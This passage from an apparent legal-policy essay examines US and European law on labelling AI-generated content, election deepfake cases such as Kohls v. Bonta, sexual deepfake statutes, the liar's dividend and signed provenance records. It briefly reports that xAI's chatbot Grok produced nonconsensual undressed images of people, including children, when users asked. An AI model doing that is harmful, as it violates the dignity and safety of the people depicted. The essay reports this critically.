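Laws rarely survive strict scrutiny but usually survive the test from *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case. A lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Court let Ohio require that disclosure.

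The Court narrowed this permissive test in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required clinics that oppose abortion to tell patients about state-funded abortions, and the Court held that abortion was not an uncontroversial topic. It also rejected a notice for unlicensed clinics as too burdensome, since a billboard reading "Choose Life" might have needed a 29-word notice in as many as 13 languages. Since then, according to Sokhansanj and Arnold, courts have struck down cancer warnings about the chemicals acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk.

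A hotel that advertises with an AI picture has a weak free speech case if the picture misleads guests, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising. If the picture is accurate, a label would not correct any deception, and a court might use the stricter *Central Hudson* test. "AI-generated" is a factual description of a picture made entirely by software, but the hotel could dispute whether it fairly describes a retouched photograph.

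A California case about a different kind of AI disclosure shows that the law here is unsettled. The state's AB 2013 requires developers to publish summaries of their models' training data. Elon Musk's company xAI sued, and on 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people compare products, but he declined to apply *Zauderer*, which the Supreme Court has used only for misleading advertising. He also saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. Sokhansanj and Arnold wrote in June that the case was before the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. If that court also declines to apply *Zauderer*, mandatory labels on honest AI advertisements will be harder to defend.

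### Kohls v. Bonta

The leading case on labels for political deepfakes arose from a parody released in July 2024 by Christopher Kohls, who posts political videos as "Mr Reagan". In it, an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Elon Musk shared it in a post that got more than 100 million views. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, responded that manipulating a voice in this way should be illegal. He signed two bills on 17 September, and Kohls sued the same day.

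The first law, AB 2839, applied to people who published deepfakes. It prohibited knowingly distributing, with malice, realistic altered content that was reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. The law applied from 120 days before an election, and some of its rules continued for 60 days afterwards. Anyone who received the content could sue for damages. Satire was exempt only if it carried a notice throughout the video, in letters at least as large as any other text on screen. Kohls said this notice would cover the whole picture.

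The second law, AB 2655, required platforms with more than a million California users to accept reports of deceptive election content, remove some of it and label some of the rest.

Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California blocked nearly all of the state's AB 2839 in *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024), and all of it in his final decision, *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025). California had compared the law to the free speech exceptions for fraud and defamation. Mendez replied that fraud requires reliance and actual injury, and AB 2839 required neither. Defamation law lets the injured person sue, but AB 2839 let every recipient sue, so all of Kohls's YouTube subscribers, about 360,000 people, were potential plaintiffs. The law also punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that helped one, which amounted to viewpoint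 discrimination.

The law therefore had to pass strict scrutiny. Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in fair elections and that deepfakes such as the Biden robocalls threatened it. But the state had not shown that less restrictive measures would fail. The judge suggested relying on defamation law and fact-checking, or passing a narrower law against false statements about when, where and how to vote. The law was also too vague. At the hearing, the state's lawyer would not say whether it covered the Harris parody that had inspired it.

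California argued that the satire notice was an ordinary political disclosure, which courts review less strictly. Mendez disagreed because satirists make creative work, and concluded that a required notice "would kill the joke".

It is less clear whether a smaller notice would have been lawful. In 2024 Mendez wrote that labelling requirements could be constitutional if narrowly tailored, and he left one in force for altered audio that candidates publish of themselves. It required spoken notices at the start, at the end and every two minutes. In 2025 he struck that down too, and rejected the state's offer to drop the rule on letter size. He objected that the remaining requirements would have covered satire and candidates' own content but not more harmful deception. A broader labelling duty would address that objection but compel more people to speak, so fixing one constitutional defect could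 make the other worse.

The final order protects only the people who sued, though anyone else facing a claim under AB 2839 could cite its reasoning. Mendez separately struck down AB 2655 because it conflicted with Section 230, and California appealed. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a running case history by Kohls's lawyers, dates the state's opening brief to January 2026 and the reply to March, and lists no ruling. FIRE's *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026) argues that AB 2655 violates the First Amendment as well as Section 230. The appeal concerns only AB 2655, which regulates platforms, so it probably won't settle what label a state can require on satire.

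### Hawaii, Montana and Minnesota

Hawaii's law had almost the same defects. In election years, Act 191 prohibited recklessly distributing deceptive AI election advertisements from February until the general election. Publishers could avoid liability by showing a notice throughout the video, as large as the largest text in it, and citing any original recording they had altered. *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes at length from Judge Shanlyn Park's decision of 30 January 2026. Park objected that the law punished a mere risk of harm, and that Hawaii had not shown that replying to fakes, teaching voters to recognize them or enforcing existing laws would be inadequate. The state's own expert agreed that education would help but said it would cost more. Park held that the extra cost did not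 justify restricting speech.

Park may have been too optimistic about these alternatives, since fact-checks of political deepfakes do not seem to repair politicians' reputations. But under strict scrutiny the state must prove that the alternatives would fail, so mixed evidence counts against the state.

Montana's law restricting AI-generated political content applied in the 60 days before an election. Dan Bartel, a former state senator, sent voters AI images of three candidates holding pride flags and wearing pronoun buttons, according to KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court* (2026). Three complaints followed. Just before a court hearing in August 2026, the state's election regulator concluded that the mailers were satire and announced that the complaints would be dismissed, according to *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client's AI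 Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026) by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents Bartel. In September, a federal judge ruled for Bartel's political committee on First Amendment grounds, according to Hansen's *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*.

Minnesota's deepfake law has survived so far, but no court has upheld it against the First Amendment. The law makes it a crime to share something one knows is a deepfake within 90 days of an election, with the intent to hurt a candidate or influence the result. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports that in February 2026 an appeals court refused to suspend the law because the state legislator challenging it had waited 16 months to ask. In a separate challenge by Musk's X Corp., a judge rejected the company's Section 230 argument in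 December 2025 without ruling on its free speech claim, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. The state has since asked the judge to dismiss X's amended complaint, arguing that the company faces no credible threat of prosecution (Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*).

California and Hawaii prohibited deceptive content but let people avoid liability by labeling it, while Minnesota made some deepfakes a crime. None of these laws resembles a general duty to label AI content, so the rulings give at least as much reason for caution about broad liability as about labels.

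### Whether an origin label is a neutral fact

FIRE considers compulsory labels, watermarks and even metadata to be compelled speech. It accepts that a state can require factual disclosures to keep advertising from deceiving consumers, but argues that this exception cannot justify requiring a notice on nearly all AI-generated media, because such a rule is not aimed at any particular problem. FIRE also expects candidates to abuse the rules. Because no reliable technology can detect all AI content, a candidate could challenge any unflattering video and leave its maker to pay for a defence. Montana's three complaints make that fear more credible.

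Defenders of labels reply that "AI-generated" is a factual statement about how a video was made and implies no opinion about what it shows. A short notice is also less restrictive than a ban because the video stays online. They can cite *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), in which eight justices upheld a requirement that outside groups' television ads about candidates name whoever was responsible for them, both aloud and on screen for at least four seconds. Even in *Riley*, the Court noted that a state could make fundraisers disclose that they were professionals, which is similar to making a chatbot disclose that it is a machine.

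These precedents give more support to disclosing who is speaking than to disclosing which software they used. Knowing who sponsored an advertisement helps voters judge its motives, but they often learn nothing from knowing that it used AI. An AI label is also less neutral than its wording suggests, since experiments found that people believe true claims less when the accompanying image is labeled. A state's disclosure law would have the best chance of surviving a free speech challenge if it required only a brief notice, covered only realistic depictions of real people doing things they did not do, and exempted obvious satire.

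Mei (2026), in *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, agrees that under current law the First Amendment protects AI-generated content despite its harms, and that courts will probably reject most duties on platforms to remove content or explain their decisions. But she argues that the doctrine has gone wrong because courts have come to value a speaker's control over its own message above the public's access to information, which lets companies block laws meant to protect democratic debate.

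### Whose speech is a hidden mark?

A hidden mark doesn't cover the comedian's picture or interrupt the joke, so Mendez's main objection to California's notice doesn't apply to it. It is unclear whether the mark counts as speech. A court could compare it to a serial number on a camera, which identifies a product without expressing anything. But the mark is meant to convey that AI made the file, and in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) the Supreme Court treated creating and sharing information as speech.

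If a mark is speech, it seems most naturally the provider's, since the provider has to add it. It would then be a factual statement about the provider's own product, much like the summaries in the xAI case. Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that courts are more comfortable with disclosures that explain how a product works than with ones that imply it is harmful.

A user could object that the file is their work and that the state is making it carry a message they did not choose. The objection is stronger for text, because a text watermark affects which words the model outputs. It would be stronger still if the mark identified the user, since the Supreme Court has protected anonymous political leaflets.

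When a platform has to turn the mark into a visible label, it is also speaking. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about what to show in its feeds as expressive. The parts of a disclosure system that viewers never see therefore face the least constitutional risk.

### Whether liability is always the gentler rule

Common law fraud generally restricts speech less than mandatory disclosure does, as supporters of liability often assume, because its requirements of knowledge, intent, reliance and loss leave honest people alone. But deceived voters usually lose no money, so legislators who want liability to cover election deepfakes have to drop some of these requirements. Each one they drop exposes more lawful speech to lawsuits.

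Large damages can also silence people who have a good defence. An Alabama jury awarded an official $500,000 over a civil rights advertisement that contained minor errors and did not name him. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court overturned the award and ruled that officials can win damages for a false statement about their conduct only if they prove that the speaker knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Without that rule, critics might keep quiet even about things they believed to be true.

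*Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988) is closer to the satirical video. Hustler had published a fake advertisement in which the preacher Jerry Falwell described having sex with his mother. Small print at the bottom labeled it a parody that was not to be taken seriously. The jury found that nobody could reasonably have believed the ad, but still awarded Falwell $200,000 for emotional distress. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the award, more than four years after the ad appeared. The label left the joke intact but did not prevent the lawsuit. Many comedians could not afford to litigate for that long, as a large publisher could.

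A comedian might therefore prefer a law that requires a few words in the corner of a video to one that lets any offended viewer sue. However, the labelling duty would also apply to thousands of people whom nobody would have sued.

### Proportionality in Europe

European law has no comparable presumption against compelled speech. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of expression but allows restrictions that are prescribed by law and necessary in a democratic society for certain aims, such as protecting the rights of others. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights similarly requires a restriction to have a legal basis, respect the essence of the right, serve a genuine public interest and be proportionate to it.

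Health warnings show how European and American law differ. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice upheld a directive requiring warnings on 65 percent of the front and back of cigarette packets. In 2019, as Mendez noted, an American appeals court rejected San Francisco's plan for warnings covering 20 percent of advertisements for sugary drinks. Smoking is more dangerous than sugary drinks, but the American court held that an undue burden invalidates even an accurate and uncontroversial warning. A short AI label on a hotel's picture is a very light requirement by European standards.

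Political speech and satire get much stronger protection in Europe than advertising does. In *Eon v. France* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights, which enforces the Convention, ruled against a suspended fine of €30 for waving a rude placard at the French president, because criminal penalties might discourage satire. In *Salov v. Ukraine* (2005), it held that Ukraine had violated Article 10 by convicting a man who, during an election, passed around a forged newspaper reporting the president's death. The court reached this decision partly because nobody had proved that he meant to deceive voters. It has also limited damages, finding in *Tolstoy Miloslavsky v. the United Kingdom* (1995) that a £1.5 million libel award violated freedom of expression because of its size and the lack of safeguards against excessive awards.

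Article 50 will probably survive as a whole because its notice is factual and it already makes allowances for personal posts and evident satire. A challenger could cite the mixed experimental evidence to argue that labels are not suited to preventing deception, but the Court of Justice usually gives legislators wide discretion on such questions. Marking duties raise even less concern about expression, and AI companies would be more likely to object to their cost.

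The harder cases will involve particular speakers, such as a comedian whose deadpan satire looks real at first and so may not be "evident" enough for the lighter notice. If an authority fined the comedian for leaving the ordinary label off such a video, a court could read the satire exception more generously than the Commission does, or find the fine disproportionate, without striking down Article 50. European judges' ability to adjust a rule to the case makes broad labelling laws easier to keep, but it leaves the comedian less certain in advance of what the law requires. If the comedian counts as a small business with a turnover of €40,000, the maximum fine would be €1,200, probably far less than the cost of defending a lawsuit.

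## Harms that do not depend on a deceived victim acting

Fraud requires a victim who acted on a lie and lost something as a result, so voters who believe a deepfake usually have no fraud claim. AI content can also hurt people when nobody acts on it, and sometimes when nobody believes it.

### Sexual deepfakes

Sexual deepfakes show real people naked or in sexual acts that never took place. The people shown know the images are fake, and many viewers do too. Cole (2026) reports in *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites* that the seized sites carried "hyper-realistic" sexual images of 1,200 people. Visitors to a celebrity deepfake site presumably know the images are fake, so they would learn nothing new from a label.

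The same was true of the pictures that Grok, xAI's chatbot, produced around the start of 2026. Mike Masnick (2026) of the blog Techdirt describes how Grok publicly put people, including children, into bikinis or otherwise stripped them in pictures when users asked. It was no secret that Grok had made the pictures, but the people in them had not consented.

A former boyfriend leaked a genuine explicit video of the American celebrity Paris Hilton when she was 19, and she says that more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her exist online. In CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026), she describes the injury as having "your body exposed without your consent", which does not depend on whether viewers think the images are real.

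A label helps with one part of the harm, since it might stop an employer or a relative from mistaking a fake picture for a real one. But it can also weaken the victim's legal position, because defamation law requires a false statement, and someone who writes "fake" across the image can argue that they made none. Fraud law does not apply, because the person shown was never deceived and the viewers lost nothing.

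### A crime, a removal duty and a proposed right to sue

Congress responded with rules based on consent. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish, or threaten to publish, intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, whether the images are genuine or realistic fakes. The maximum sentence for publishing is two years if the person shown is an adult and three if they are a minor.

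The Act also requires platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. According to the National Law Review, they must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove known copies. This duty took effect on 19 May 2026. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it, and Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) puts the penalty at $53,088 per violation. Victims can complain to the FTC, but the Act gives them no right to sue.

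The first person convicted under the Act was James Strahler, an Ohio man who harassed several women with real and AI-generated sexual images. He used dozens of AI platforms and more than 100 AI models, according to Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026), so a rule binding only the largest providers would have left him many others to use. In September 2026 a judge sentenced him to 15 years (Cole, 2026, *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*). He had also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child sexual abuse, which presumably account for most of the sentence.

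Police found Strahler because he kept contacting his victims. One woman reported that she and her mother had received 31 calls and texts in nine days. Harassers often know their targets, so they are easier to find than thieves abroad, and criminal law has a better chance of deterring them.

It is less clear that the Act will reach someone who makes a single fake of a classmate. Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026) summarizes a Court Watch report that raises this doubt. By July 2026 the Justice Department had won three cases involving manipulated sexual images, all against people who had targeted several women. Three cases are too few to settle the question, and prosecutors naturally start with the worst offenders.

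In October 2026, American and French authorities also seized two websites that carried child sexual abuse material and deepfakes, and arrested a 25-year-old suspected administrator in France, according to *FBI, French authorities seize deepfake CSAM-for-sale websites* (Johnson, 2026). Seizing a site removes all its pictures at once, and nobody has to prove who uploaded each one.

Enforcement of the removal duty has been milder. JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 'nudify' websites* (2026) describes warning letters the FTC sent to 12 websites that use AI to undress people in photographs. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) was still inviting victims to report platforms that had ignored their requests. Neither the letters nor the invitation shows how often platforms meet the 48-hour deadline. Free speech groups fear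 that platforms will delete lawful pictures because the deadline leaves little time to check a complaint.

The DEFIANCE Act would let victims sue. Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, a guide to the bill, lists its main terms:

- The victim could sue anyone who knowingly made or shared a sexual deepfake, requested and received one, or kept one intending to share it.
- The defendant must have known that there was no consent, or recklessly ignored the question.
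- Damages would be $150,000, or $250,000 if the deepfake was connected with sexual assault, stalking or harassment. Victims could claim their actual losses and the defendant's profits instead.
- Victims would have ten years to sue and could use a pseudonym.

Fixed damages remove the need to measure humiliation in money. The bill also provides that labelling an image as fake is no defence. This is useful because the TAKE IT DOWN Act covers only fakes that a reasonable person, viewing them as a whole, could not tell from an authentic picture. A defendant might argue that a large label takes an image outside that definition.

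The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act on 13 January 2026, but the House of Representatives has not voted on it. Fight for the Future warns in *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* that supporters will have to start again if the House does not act before this Congress ends. In June, the Senate Judiciary Committee advanced a broader bill, apparently the NO FAKES Act. According to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026), it would require platforms to remove AI-generated images, sexual or not, of people who had not licensed them.

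Minnesota has gone further and prohibited the technology for making nude fakes. xAI sued to block that law in July 2026. Masnick condemns nudify apps but thinks the law is clearly unconstitutional because it is so broad. A law against publishing a particular image is easier to draft narrowly, but it applies only after the image is public.

### The liar's dividend

People can exploit AI without using it by dismissing genuine evidence as AI-made, a benefit known as the liar's dividend. The Brennan Center's *Deepfakes, Elections, and Shrinking the Liar's Dividend* cites the 2016 *Access Hollywood* tape, in which Donald Trump boasted about groping women. Trump apologized within hours, and only the next year reportedly suggested that the tape was not authentic. A candidate today could call such a tape AI-generated from the start.

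Suppose the candidate in the satirical video really had confessed, a waiter had filmed the confession, and the candidate called the recording a deepfake. No labelling duty would apply, because the recording contains no AI content. The candidate's denial is a deliberate lie, but voters who believe it would have no claim, because they lose nothing that a court could measure. The waiter might sue for defamation if the candidate accused them of forging the video.

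Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested whether such denials work in five online experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read about or watched one of four real scandals in which a politician had made offensive remarks. Some then saw an invented response in which the politician called the story false or the video a deepfake, and blamed either the general spread of misinformation or political opponents. The table shows how much each response raised support for the politician compared with saying nothing.

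| How participants learned of the scandal | Blaming misinformation in general | Blaming opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Text, four experiments combined | 0.17 standard deviations | 0.21 standard deviations |
| Video, February 2021 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Video, November 2022 | No clear effect | 0.14 standard deviations |

In the first experiment, about 44 percent of those who read about the scandal and saw no response opposed the politician. Either denial cut that to between 32 and 34 percent. In the last experiment, the share who believed the politician had made the remark fell from 44 percent to about 35 percent. The denials worked on supporters of both the politician's party and the opposing party.

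Two other results make the dividend look less alarming. A false claim of misinformation did better than an apology, but not significantly better than a plain denial, which politicians could issue long before AI. In another of the experiments, adding a fact-check removed the false claim's benefit, though outside an experiment the fact-check may arrive days later.

Video seemed fairly resistant to denial in these experiments, but they ended just as generative AI was becoming widely available. In early 2024, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026, *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*) showed 182 people in Germany a genuine video of one of two little-known American politicians slurring a speech, followed by either an apology or a claim that the video was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the politicians scored 4.4 and 4.1 after the false claim, and about 3.0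 after the apology. People who read the false claim were also more inclined to think the video was manipulated.

That is a large effect, but the comparison with an apology probably exaggerates it, since a politician who apologizes admits to being drunk at work. Grohmann and colleagues had no group in which the politician stayed silent. They estimate that only about a sixth of the advantage came from people doubting the video. Most participants were students, and none had any stake in the politician. The result is a good reason to repeat the earlier video experiments now, but it is weak evidence of how much a denial would help a candidate voters know.

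### Signing genuine recordings

A camera that attaches a signed provenance record gives the waiter an answer to the candidate's denial. California's rule for cameras and recorders, which starts in 2028, should make such records more common. But as more people sign their recordings, the remaining unsigned ones become easier to deny. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this as an inference by a voter who sees a recording that has passed a deepfake detector. If forgers cannot obtain a valid signature, Bayes' rule gives the chance *D* that an unsigned recording is fabricated:

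*D = b(1 − s) / [b(1 − s) + (1 − b)(1 − q)(1 − f)]*

Here *b* is the share of all recordings that are fabricated, *s* the share of fabrications the detector catches, *f* the share of genuine recordings it wrongly flags, and *q* the share of genuine recordings that carry a signature. *D* measures how believable a denial is from someone caught on a genuine but unsigned recording.

Suppose 10 percent of recordings are fabricated, and the detector catches 80 percent of those and wrongly flags 5 percent of genuine ones.

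| Genuine recordings that are signed | Chance that an unsigned recording is fabricated |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| 50% | 4% |
| 90% | 19% |
| 99% | 70% |

Unsigned recordings are less credible in the last row than in the first only because so few genuine ones remain among them. The fakes are no better or more common. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls this loss of credibility "a price on not signing".

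When genuine recordings are doubted because they are unsigned, the people affected may be those whose evidence matters most. A witness with an old phone cannot sign a recording. A whistleblower may refuse to, for fear that the signed record will identify the device and its owner. Creators can keep such details private, but someone filming the police may not want to rely on that. Others will sign, but lose the record when a platform removes it. Courts and newsrooms can reduce this harm by treating a signature as one piece of evidence among several, and by never taking its absence as proof of forgery.

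A valid signature will not persuade everyone either. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) analyses replies to an AI-generated recording that circulated in Sudan during the civil war. Only 10.3 percent of the comments mentioned the use of AI, while 37 percent expressed distrust of the source and 15.1 percent supported the person in the recording. People who comment on political posts are probably more partisan than most, so a signature might be more persuasive to undecided viewers, particularly if a news organization they trust explains it.

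### Harm spread thinly over many people

Each realistic fake may make people slightly less willing to believe the next genuine recording. That harm falls on journalists, witnesses and everyone who relies on them, and hardly at all on whoever published the fake. Nobody can sue over it, because no single fake caused the loss and no one person has lost enough.

The same problem arises with small deceptions. Suppose 160,000 people watch a fake video of a dog rescuing a child, and each would have paid five cents not to be fooled. The total harm is $8,000, but no viewer will go to court over five cents, so liability gives the video's maker no reason to be honest. This is the strongest argument for an ex ante rule such as a labelling duty, which does not depend on a victim suing and would cost the maker almost nothing.

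The size of the loss of trust is uncertain. In a British experiment with about 2,000 people, published in 2020, Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick found that a deepfake of Barack Obama was more likely to leave viewers uncertain than to deceive them, and that this uncertainty reduced their trust in news on social media. But Schiff, Schiff and Bueno found that politicians' false claims of misinformation did not measurably change trust in the media compared with silence. Grohmann and colleagues found no direct effect either. People in their study who took the genuine video for a fake tended to trust the media less, but the correlation was weak (−0.20), and the distrust may have come first.

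Most of the long-term decline in Americans' trust in the mass media happened before the public had generative AI, which is also a reason for caution about blaming AI for it. According to Gallup, the share of Americans with at least a fair amount of trust fell from 72 percent in 1976 to 32 percent in 2016, and was 28 percent in 2025. AI may have contributed to the recent decline.

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that fears about AI misinformation were overblown. They reasoned that falsehoods were already plentiful and that low demand limits their influence. More realistic fakes add little if people mainly accept stories that suit their politics, as many of the Sudanese commenters seem to have done. This argument is more convincing about elections than about trust in recordings. Someone who never believes a fake may still learn to doubt genuine footage, and a survey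 experiment that shows people one video cannot measure the effect of years of exposure.

Even if the harm is large, a labelling rule reduces it only if the labels are reliable enough to restore people's trust in what they see. In the September audit, a third of deepfakes were labelled, which is too few to do that. Labels that make people doubt true claims could add to the harm.

The table shows whether each rule applies to these harms in principle, with ordinary fraud for comparison.

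| Harm | Duty to mark or label AI content | Liability for fraudulent misrepresentation |
|---|---|---|
| Money lost by someone who acted on a fake | Yes | Yes |
| Humiliation by a sexual deepfake | Partly; private posters may be exempt, and a label leaves the main injury | No; nobody relied on it |
| Reputation damaged by a fake | Yes | No; defamation law may apply |
| Genuine recording dismissed as AI-made | No; there is no AI content to label | No; voters have no measurable loss |
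| Falling trust in recordings and news | Yes | No; no single lie caused the loss |
| Small deceptions of many viewers | Yes | Only for viewers who acted on the lie and lost money, and few would sue |
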